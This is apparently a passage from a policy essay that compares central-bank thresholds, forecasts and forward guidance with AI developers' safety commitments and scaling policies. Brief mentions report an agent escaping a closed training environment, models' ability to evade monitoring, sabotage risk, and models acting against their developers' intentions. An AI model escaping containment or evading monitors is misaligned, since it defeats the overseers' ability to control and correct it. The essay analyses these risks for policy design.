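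The proposal reverses the burden of proof. Under an ordinary if-then commitment, a developer continues unless a test shows danger, so a long recognition lag makes the commitment less safe. Under a shared limit, the developer goes no further until it can show that its monitoring works, so late evidence delays the developer but doesn't leave it facing the danger unprepared.

Perplexity also has a short recognition lag, since developers can measure it during pretraining. And it reflects gains from better algorithms, which a cap on computing power would miss. For this reason, Tenobrus, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

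Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but listed three drawbacks. One, he explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have missed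 nearly everything OpenAI's models learned to do in that time.

The second drawback Kaplan names is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable. Central bankers know this problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. A third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

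Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger, but they take longer to collect. A sensible combination might use perplexity as the early trigger and let any of the slower measures trigger the response too.

### Three promises about interest rates

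Central banks have tried announcing thresholds at least three times since 2012. Conditions were difficult because the policy rate was already near zero, so officials could do little more by cutting it. They instead promised to keep it there until the economy improved, because people who expect low rates to last will lend, borrow and invest on better terms today.

| | Fed, December 2012 | Bank of England, August 2013 | Fed, September 2020 |
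|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for a first rise | Unemployment no longer above 6.5 percent | Unemployment down to 7 percent | Maximum employment, and inflation at 2 percent and on course to exceed it |
| Latest unemployment rate at the time | 7.7 percent | 7.8 percent | 8.4 percent |
| Condition met | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 | Early 2022, in the Fed's judgement |
| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 | March 2022 |

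These were promises to wait, while an if-then commitment is a promise to act. If a central bank's threshold was reached too early, the bank could keep waiting without breaking its promise. An AI developer in the same position must either pay for safeguards it no longer thinks necessary or publicly change its threshold.

### The Fed's 6.5 percent

Before December 2012, the Fed had tied its promise of near-zero interest rates to a date, most recently mid-2015. Charles Evans, the president of the Chicago Fed, had urged it to name economic conditions instead. That December, the Fed said it would keep the rate near zero "at least as long as the unemployment rate remains above 6-1/2 percent". The promise would lapse sooner if the Fed forecast inflation above 2.5 percent one to two years ahead, or if the public's long-term expectations of inflation began to drift. Ben Bernanke, then the chair, stressed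 that the Fed would not automatically raise the rate when unemployment reached 6.5 percent.

Unemployment reached that level about a year sooner than the Fed had expected. Part of the fall came from people retiring or giving up looking for work, because the official rate does not count them as unemployed. The share of adults working or looking for work dropped from 63.6 percent to 62.8 percent in less than a year and a half. Inflation stayed well below 2 percent, so the Fed had little reason to raise rates. In December 2013 it said it would probably wait until "well past the time" that unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, it dropped the 6.5 percent threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information.

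The promise did little harm and may have helped while it lasted. Its weakness was that it relied on the unemployment rate. Unemployment usually falls because employers are hiring, which is what the Fed cared about, but it can fall for other reasons. Scores on a biology test have the same weakness. They usually rise because a model has become more useful to someone in a laboratory, but they can also rise because the questions have leaked into its training data. A developer can reduce the problem by requiring a second, different kind of test before it acts, though this lengthens the recognition lag.

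### How Britain reached 7 percent in months

In August 2013, about five weeks after Mark Carney became governor, the Bank of England announced that it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. This threshold had three exceptions, which commentators called "knockouts": forecast inflation of 2.5 percent or more 18 to 24 months ahead, unstable inflation expectations, and a threat to financial stability.

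The Bank forecast that unemployment would take about three years to fall to 7 percent. By January 2014 the published rate was 7.1 percent, and in April it was 6.9. Output had grown faster than expected, but output per hour had barely improved, so employers needed many more workers. Pay still rose slowly, which suggested that plenty of people were available for work and that inflation was not about to rise sharply.

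Unemployment was a reasonable measure to watch, but the Bank set the threshold at the wrong level. In February 2014 it moved to a broader assessment of how much spare capacity the economy had. It didn't raise its rate until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent. By then it thought unemployment could fall to about 4.5 percent before pushing up inflation, which nobody at the Bank knew in 2013. The threshold was 0.8 points below the unemployment rate at the time, and it had looked distant only because the Bank expected unemployment to fall so slowly.

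A threshold for AI can also go wrong because the surrounding conditions change. If a developer defines danger as a large improvement on the help people can already get, and compares each new model with the previous year's tools, every step may look small even though the total is large. Anthropic's first policy compared models with the risk from sources such as search engines and textbooks "today". OpenAI avoids this drift in its biological threshold by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021. If society's defences improve, a fixed baseline may make the safeguards stricter than they need to be, but for a danger of this size that seems better than making them too weak.

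### The Fed's missing exception in 2020

For most of the decade before the pandemic, US inflation had been a little too low, and the Fed expected its policy rate to be stuck near zero more often in future. To address this, it promised in September 2020 to keep the rate near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was "on track to moderately exceed 2 ...". The president of the Dallas Fed voted against the promise because he wanted to keep more flexibility.

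Inflation passed 2 percent in March 2021 and kept climbing. The Fed did not raise its rate until March 2022, when the latest figure showed consumer prices up 7.9 percent over the year. Because all the conditions had to be met, the date depended on the slowest one, maximum employment, for which the Fed had given no number. Unlike the promises of 2012 and 2013, this one did not set a level of forecast inflation at which it would lapse.

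Athanasios Orphanides, a former governor of Cyprus's central bank, argues in the same volume as Cochrane that the Fed got "trapped in the forward guidance" and acted far too late. Because the Fed held its policy rate steady as inflation rose, the one-year real interest rate fell below −4 percent, which stimulated an economy that was already growing fast. Orphanides thinks the Fed would have done better if it had published the results of simple rules as it went along and explained any lasting departure from them. At the end of 2021, inflation without food and energy was about 5 percent. Even with a neutral real rate of only 0.5 percent and no output gap, Taylor's formula gives a policy rate of roughly 5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 7 percent. Few economists would have wanted to raise the rate that far at once, but if the Fed had published that figure, it would have had to defend keeping its rate near zero.

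The promise has a serious defence. It was meant to bring back jobs, and unemployment fell from 8.4 percent to 3.8 percent in a year and a half, far faster than after the 2008 crisis. The 2020 statement also let the Fed change course if risks to its goals emerged, so officials were free to act sooner. They mostly chose not to because they, like most forecasters, expected the inflation to fade. They might have made the same mistake without the promise.

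An earlier rise might not have changed much either. Orphanides accepts that some of the inflation was unavoidable, and higher interest rates could not have unblocked ports or produced more gas. The Bank of England raised rates three months before the Fed, and British inflation peaked higher, at 11.1 percent, though Britain was also hit harder by gas prices. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, argued in 2022 that policy had begun to tighten well before March. The Fed's signals had helped lift the yield on two-year government bonds from about 0.25 percent in September 2021 to 0.75 percent in December, which Waller equated to two ordinary rate rises.

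The promise probably delayed the first rate rise by some months and made inflation somewhat worse, but it wasn't the main cause. The general permission to change course was too weak to help. It gave no number, so to use it the Fed would have had to admit that its plan had failed, which was hard to do while its own forecast showed the problem going away. Cochrane recalls that many people assumed the strategy contained an emergency plan for raising rates quickly if inflation surged. "Apparently not," he writes, and suggests that the Fed test its policy against shocks it doesn't expect, as regulators test banks.

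AI developers can make the same omission. They write triggers for the dangers they have in mind, and a company may come to treat everything below those triggers as safe. Karnofsky granted that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, and argued that safeguards such as strong security for weights would help against many of them. Some dangers will still first appear in an incident rather than a test score. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. A commitment could list the kinds of incident that require work to stop, whatever the tests have found, and name the person who can order the stop.

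## Third answer: act on forecasts before the threshold is reached

A trigger responds to something that has already happened. If a rate rise takes two years to bring inflation down, a central bank that waits for inflation to rise can do little about inflation over the next two years. Central banks with an inflation target therefore tend to aim at the inflation they expect in about two years, and use today's figure mainly to improve that forecast. An AI developer can likewise start work on safeguards before any test has detected a danger.

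### Why aim two years ahead

Lars Svensson, in *How Should Monetary Policy Respond to Shocks While Maintaining Long-Run Price Stability?* (1996), reduced the argument to two equations. A higher policy rate lowers output after a year, and lower output reduces inflation a year after that:

inflation next year = inflation now + a × output gap now + a shock

output gap next year = b × output gap now − c × (real rate − neutral real rate) + a shock

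Here a, b and c are positive numbers, and the shocks are unpredictable and average zero. Today's policy rate has no effect on inflation this year or next. The first inflation it can change is two years away, and combining the equations gives a forecast for it:

inflation in two years = inflation now + a × (1 + b) × output gap now − a × c × (real rate − neutral real rate)

If the central bank cares only about inflation, its best policy is to set the rate so that this forecast equals the target. Shocks will still push inflation away from the target, but no policy can offset a shock before it occurs.

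Suppose that a and b are 0.5, c is 1 and the target is 2 percent (these numbers are invented). Inflation is exactly on target, but the economy is producing 1 percent more than it can sustain. With the real rate at neutral, inflation would reach 2.75 percent in two years. To prevent this, the bank must hold the real rate 1.5 points above neutral. If no shocks arrive, events run like this:

| | Inflation | Output gap | Real rate, relative to neutral |
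|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| After one year | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| After two years | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bank acts on its forecast, so it tightens while inflation is on target and loosens a year later, when inflation is above target. An official who looked only at the current figure would do nothing in the first year and raise the rate in the second, when the economy is already shrinking. With a good forecast, the bank avoids this overshoot.

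A bank that also wants steady output should bring the forecast back to the target gradually. In both cases Svensson would rather commit a central bank to a target for its forecast than to a formula for its policy rate. In his small model the best policy rate has the same form as Taylor's rule, because inflation and the output gap contain everything that helps predict inflation. Real forecasters also use oil prices, taxes and exchange rates. A bank that aims at its forecast can respond to news about these at once, without first having to explain why it is changing a formula.

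All this assumes that the bank has a roughly correct model and that its errors cancel out over time. In 1959 Friedman told Congress that nobody "really knows how to lean today against next year's wind". *Risk Management in Monetary Policymaking* (Kliesen, 2023), a study of the best-known attempt to do so, opens with that remark.

### The Fed's rises of 1994

At the start of 1994 the Fed's policy rate had been 3 percent for more than a year, which was about zero after inflation. Consumer price inflation had slowed over the previous year from 3.25 to 2.5 percent. On February 4 the Fed raised the rate by a quarter of a point anyway.

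Greenspan (1994) explained the decision to Congress later that month. He said that when policy is too loose, price indexes may not show it for a year or more. If the Fed waited for inflation to worsen, "it would have waited far too long", and small steps would no longer be enough. It would then need harsher steps that hurt the economy. He called the February rise "low-cost insurance".

The Fed raised the rate seven times, to 6 percent by February 1995, then cut it three times when the economy softened more than the Fed wanted, according to Brookings. There was no recession, and in the spring of 1995 inflation was only slightly higher than when the rises began. By conventional wisdom, this was the Fed's only "soft landing" in 60 years, but Blinder (2023), in *Landings, Soft and Hard*, looked at eleven episodes of rising rates and concluded that the Fed's record was better than that.

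The forecasts behind the rate rises were not especially good. Kliesen finds that the Fed's staff predicted slightly too much inflation throughout. In March 1994 Greenspan told the committee that inflation was, if anything, lower than expected, and wondered whether workers' productivity was growing faster than the figures showed. He later concluded that it was. So the rises may have prevented a surge in inflation, or part of that surge might not have happened even without them, and there is no way to find out.

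An AI developer could check its forecasts more easily than a central bank can. A rate rise changes the inflation that officials were trying to predict, but tighter security for a model's weights doesn't change what the model can do. If a developer forecasts that a model will be able to help a novice build a weapon by June, and puts safeguards in place by May, it can still test the model in June to see whether the forecast was right. Over several models, it could build a record of its errors, which it needs to decide how early to act.

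The Fed could act on a doubtful forecast partly because it could raise rates a little at a time. Several members wanted a first rise of half a point in February. Greenspan argued for a quarter point because investors weren't expecting more, and even that set off a sharp fall in bond prices. If the forecast had turned out badly wrong, the Fed could have stopped after one or two small rises. AI commitments have mostly lacked such small steps. For AI that automates research, though, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for milder versions of the safeguards.

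### What the Fed expected in 2021

In March 2021 none of the Fed's policymakers expected inflation above 3 percent that year, according to Waller (2022), in *Reflections on Monetary Policy in 2021*. They revised their forecasts upwards at every quarterly round, and so did private forecasters. The Federal Reserve published the two sets side by side:

| Forecast made in | Fed policymakers (median) | Private forecasters (average) |
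|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| June 2021 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| September 2021 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| December 2021 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

*Forecast inflation for 2021, in percent, from the fourth quarter of 2020 to the fourth quarter of 2021.*

These revisions mostly caught up with price rises that had already happened. The 2022 forecast was the one that mattered for policy, because a rate rise in mid-2021 would have had little effect before then. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) for June, the median forecast for 2022 was 2.1 percent inflation, with the policy rate still near zero at the end of that year. Inflation on this measure was a little under 6 percent in both 2021 and 2022, and the Fed raised its rate by 4.25 points during 2022. Davis (2023), in *Comments on "The Fed"*, summarises the economist Mickey Levy's criticism that the Fed kept adding the latest surprise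 to its forecast for the current year while still predicting a quick return to 2 percent.

The policymakers had reasons to expect inflation to fall. Waller lists a one-time burst of government spending, blocked supply chains and a surge in demand for goods, all of which looked temporary. Monthly inflation excluding food and energy slowed from 0.62 percent in April to 0.24 percent in September. Employers also seemed to be hiring slowly in late summer, but later revisions to the reports added nearly 1.5 million jobs. Forecasts start from current data, so errors in the data lead to errors in the forecasts.

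The Fed's forecast error was enough to make it raise rates too late. Even if the committee had followed Svensson's advice exactly, it would have seen almost no reason to raise rates in June 2021 if it believed its own forecast of 2.1 percent inflation for 2022. Critics blame the strategy the Fed adopted in 2020, which gave up acting ahead of inflation. That strategy did encourage delay, as the promise to wait for maximum employment showed.

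In June all 18 officials rated their uncertainty about inflation as higher than usual, and 13 thought inflation was more likely to come in above their forecasts than below, up from five in March. Yet 11 of the 18 still expected a policy rate near zero at the end of 2022. Under Svensson's model, their uncertainty was no reason to plan for a higher rate, because the best policy rate depends only on the central forecast.

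The Fed also publishes a range around each median, based on forecast errors over the previous 20 years, that should contain the outcome about 70 percent of the time. For 2022 the range ran from 1.1 to 3.1 percent, or 1 percentage point on either side of the median. Actual inflation missed the median by nearly four times that much. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, a miss that large would occur less than once in a thousand years. More likely, forecasters had learned little about how wrong they could be from 20 years of mostly low and stable inflation.

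### How wide a buffer has to be

Anthropic (2023), the first version of the company's scaling policy, called for internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and did not commit the company to any action. The policy relied on its sixfold buffer instead. If a model passed the threshold during training anyway, staff had to lock down its weights immediately, and senior executives had to consider deleting them.

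Choosing a buffer's width also requires a forecast of how fast models will improve while the developer responds. The developer must also know how far below the threshold its tests give warning. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it didn't always know this (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. No available technique could predict the buffer with confidence, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

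The width itself is a matter of arithmetic. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so it is easiest to count in doublings. A sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings. As before, the minimum buffer is

growth per month × expected total lag.

With only this much, the safeguards would arrive late about half the time, because the lag may be longer than expected and the tests may underrate the model. A developer that wants to be in time in 95 percent of cases should add a margin:

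1.64 × √[(growth per month × standard deviation of the lag)² + (standard deviation of the measurement error)²]

This assumes that the two errors are independent and that both follow a bell curve, in which 95 percent of cases lie below the point 1.64 standard deviations above the average.

The calculation takes its two growth rates from a footnote in Anthropic's current policy, which illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real progress. The rest of the calculation is new and uses invented inputs: a total lag with a mean of six months and a standard deviation of two months, and a measurement error with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

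| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings per month | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| How long a sixfold buffer lasts | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left if a model enters the buffer just after a test and the next test is six months later | 3.8 months | None |
| Buffer needed for the six-month lag, without a margin | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Buffer needed with the margin | About 7-fold | About 34-fold |

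Anthropic adopted the six-month gap between tests in 2024, after deciding that a three-month gap had led to rushed work. With this gap, a developer that just missed the crossing has 3.8 months left to decide and build at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the model passes the threshold about a month before anyone tests it. The first policy also required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which would have caught the model sooner.

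The calculation depends most on the developer's estimate of the speed of growth. Suppose a developer plans for ninefold annual growth and includes the full margin, which gives it a sevenfold buffer. If growth turns out to be 81-fold, that buffer lasts 5.3 months, less than the average lag. The inflation forecasts of 2021 also show the risk of assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve. The margin protects against errors of the size the developer has seen before, and most developers have seen only a few years of them.

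Work on the slowest safeguards has to start on a forecast, because no useful test can give warning early enough. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that security for ASL-4, the level after ASL-3, would have to make theft prohibitively expensive even for a state, and that this would probably take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". At ninefold growth a year, a two-year lag needs an 81-fold buffer and a three-year lag needs a 729-fold buffer, before any safety margin is added. A test set that far below the threshold would flag models that nobody has reason to worry about.

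### Can anyone forecast AI progress?

The evidence in late 2026 was mixed. Google DeepMind said in October that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, both of which a company can plan for.

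If that steadiness lasts, buffers are workable, because a steady index is a reasonable guide to how far a developer's models will improve over the next six or twelve months. The developer needs to know that much, but not when AI will surpass people at everything.

Forecasts of when particular abilities will arrive have been much less stable. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 said that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The expected date thus moved at least a year earlier, while a sixfold buffer at ninefold annual growth lasts less than ten months. A developer that had scheduled its security work by the old forecast could have used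 up its buffer before it learned of the change.

The main evidence for the new forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is right, growth accelerates while the developer is responding. Suppose growth runs at the ninefold rate for the first three months of a six-month lag and at the 81-fold rate for the other three. Effective compute then rises about 5.2-fold. A sixfold buffer covers this but leaves almost no room for a late test or a slow decision.

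Measurements of AI's research skill fall between these two. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. This efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

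That is very fast but also regular. If the doubling held throughout, models matched the best experts about three and a half months before they reached 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, and someone watching the trend could have predicted it. But less than a year of data on eight tasks is weak support for a forecast, and predicting a real danger from such a score is harder still. A developer may predict a model's average score quite well but have little idea when a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

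It seems reasonable, then, to trust forecasts of how fast AI will progress over the next few months and to distrust forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Even an uncertain forecast can justify hiring people and designing safeguards now, if it gives a fair chance that the capability will arrive within the time it takes to build them, but a forecast that the capability is years away is a poor reason to skip a test. The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's current policy already allows for forecasts, since it can be met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation.

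### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

Some developers now put safeguards in place once they can no longer show that a model lacks the dangerous capability, rather than relying on the central forecast. This standard requires a developer that is unsure to act as if the model has the capability.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had reached the threshold for them, because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI has used a similar standard for biology.

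Under the standard, a developer must act earlier when its forecast is less certain, which is not the case in Svensson's model. Suppose a developer's best guess is that its models will gain a capability in 12 months, with a standard deviation of four months. If it acts when the capability is more likely present than not, it acts in month 12. If it acts when it can no longer put the probability below 5 percent, it acts in the middle of month six. With a standard deviation of eight months, the first date would still be month 12, but the second would already have passed.

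The drawbacks of acting early depend on the safeguard. Blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons barely affects most users, so a developer can reasonably do it for a model that may turn out to be harmless. Halting development on the same evidence would be far more disruptive and might stop nearly every strong new model. Central banks face a version of this problem. In June 2021 the Fed could rule out neither 3 percent nor 1 percent inflation for the next year, and those two risks called for opposite policies.

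"Rule out" also needs a number, since nobody can show that the probability is zero. Without one, the decision rests on how confident the staff feel. Anthropic described this difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". So it had already promised to do part of what the threshold required, whether or not a model crossed it. It would publish a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

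The standard also gives developers a financial reason to improve their tests. Under an ordinary trigger, a developer with weak tests finds fewer dangers and has less to do. When it must rule the danger out, weak tests leave it with more safeguards to build and pay for. This works only if someone outside the company can check the claim that a danger has been ruled out, because the cheapest way for a developer to meet the standard is to accept weak evidence.

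## Fourth answer: use judgement, publish the reasons, and the problem of keeping promises

A steady pace, a trigger and a forecasting model all depend on what their designers foresaw. When something else happens, officials have to use their judgement. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The Fed promised to supply the financial system with cash and let interest rates fall. The rule that Taylor later published would not have prescribed lower rates, because its only inputs, inflation and output, had not moved.

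Relying on judgement has drawbacks when every action takes effect late. Officials lose the quick decisions and early market reactions that an announced trigger allows, and they may use their freedom to put off unpleasant decisions.

### Constrained discretion

In 1997, Ben Bernanke and the economist Frederic Mishkin proposed a compromise called constrained discretion. A central bank publicly commits to low and stable inflation, then uses its judgement about how to get there and how much to support jobs on the way. In a 2003 speech, three years before he became chair of the Fed, Bernanke argued that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but that central banks without a constraint had let inflation get out of control in the 1970s. The commitment also gives officials more room to act. If people trust that inflation will return to its target, a jump in oil prices is less likely to set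 off a round of wage and price rises.

Officials must also explain themselves. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, now 2 percent. When inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and how long it expects the miss to last. The governor wrote one every three months in 2010 and 2011, when inflation was above 3 percent. The Bank blamed a higher sales tax and more expensive imports, and kept its rate at 0.5 percent to avoid weakening a fragile economy. Inflation fell back in 2012. In 2021 the Bank again expected a rise in inflation to pass, but it was wrong.

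The letter carries no penalty. If it has any force, it is because anyone can compare inflation with the 2 percent target and ask why the last letter's forecast was wrong.

### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic moved from triggers towards judgement on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3 dropped that commitment and divided the safeguards into two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as securing model weights against theft by a state. Anthropic will argue for the industry list but does not promise to follow it if other companies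 don't.

New duties to publish replaced the promise. The table below follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The Long-Term Benefit Trust mentioned there helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company.

| Duty | When it applies | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report on all public models and the riskiest internal ones | Every 3 to 6 months | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
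| Separate analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of determining that its risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Anthropic |
| Roadmap of safety goals | At all times, with public updates | Anthropic |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | When it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information | A reviewer whom Anthropic selects and the Trust approves |

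In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also admit when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if competitors' models would create much of the same danger anyway. But readers have no published number, like the Bank of England's 2 percent inflation target, to check the explanation against.

The timetable is slow by the standards of central banks. The Fed announces its decisions on the day it makes them and publishes minutes three weeks later. A Risk Report describes the company on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change the day after that date may not appear in a report for about seven months. The 30-day rule for internal models closes part of this gap. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, which may be long after staff began to use it, so the rule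 doesn't shorten the recognition lag.

Outsiders can check the roadmap more easily because some of its goals have dates and tests. In February, Anthropic set a goal of matching or beating the participants in its public bounty programme at finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't meet it.

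### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic said it made the change because of what it had learned in two and a half years. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but they moved slowly, and its uncertainty weakened the case for urgency. A company acting alone might also be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. RAND, a research institute, has called the security needed to stop the most capable states "currently not possible".

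Competition makes each of these problems harder. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a commitment works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable. The goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons got many busy departments to cooperate on filters that some would otherwise have neglected. The security goals for the next level were so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

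In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic broke its word, and how much it had benefited from people who acted on the old promises. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. They also object that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and assesses its own performance.

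On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to favour the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better to be honest about this than to retain a promise that the company won't keep. Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Competition is a poor excuse for leaving these out, because neither would take much time.

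Although Anthropic dropped the promise, it stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November, as Eadicicco reported, it paused the general release of new advanced models. Defenders of judgement can fairly count this as a success. But few outsiders could have predicted the pause from the policy, and Anthropic can also end it on its own judgement.

### A promise that is best to make and best to break

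*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the classic argument against leaving such decisions to judgement. One of its examples is a flood plain. A government does best to announce that it will never build dams there, so that nobody moves in. But if people build houses anyway, it then does best to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the government pays to defend a town it never wanted. This happens even though nobody is foolish or learns anything new. The problem is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when it is time to carry it out.

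Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the standard version for inflation in 1983. Unexpected inflation raises output and employment for a while, because wages and contracts lag behind prices. Suppose the central bank wants to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ½ × (inflation − target)² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here b measures how much the bank values the extra jobs. For any given expectation, the loss is smallest when inflation is b points above the target. If b is 2, the four possible outcomes are:

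| | The public expects inflation at the target | The public expects inflation 2 points above it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps inflation at the target | 0 | 4 |
| The bank lets inflation run 2 points above it | −2 | 2 |

Whatever the public expects, the bank does better in the bottom row. The public knows this and expects the extra inflation, so the bank ends up with a loss of 2 and no extra jobs. If everyone had believed the bank's promise and the bank had kept it, the loss would have been 0. Regaining lost trust is so painful because a bank that keeps its promise while nobody believes it gets the worst result in the table, a recession.

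Lags make the temptation stronger. In Svensson's two equations, a rate cut raises output after one year and inflation after two. A government that faces an election next year can therefore cut rates to create jobs before the vote, and the inflation will come afterwards.

### How central banks tried to make their promises believable

One remedy is to give the decision to someone who feels the temptation less. Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. New Zealand passed a law in 1989 under which the central bank's governor agreed an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose the job for missing it. Britain let the Bank of England set interest rates from May 1997, and the countries that adopted the euro protected their new central bank's independence by treaty.

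In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence for central bank independence. They compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3 percent. Spain, New Zealand and Italy, with some of the least independent, had between 7 and 9 percent. Countries with more independent central banks did not appear to have slower growth or higher unemployment.

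A comparison of 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with strong opponents of inflation, especially in their financial sectors, get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence made little difference once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation. Other researchers found that in poorer countries, a central bank's legal independence predicted inflation poorly. Frequent changes of governor predicted it better, but high inflation can also cause governors to lose their jobs.

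Britain in 1997 provides a cleaner test, because the announcement of central bank independence came as a surprise. The long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point soon afterwards, so investors evidently thought the change would matter. But formal independence may not be enough. President Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election, and Burns did, although the law allowed him to refuse.

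Independence therefore probably helps, but less than the 1993 comparison suggests, and mainly when politicians respect it. Some central bankers doubt that time inconsistency was ever the main problem. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair in the mid-1990s, wrote that he had never seen colleagues tempted to create surprise inflation.

### A reason not to find the danger

At Anthropic, by contrast, an insider, Karnofsky, has described the temptation. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, and he saw little public benefit in that. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

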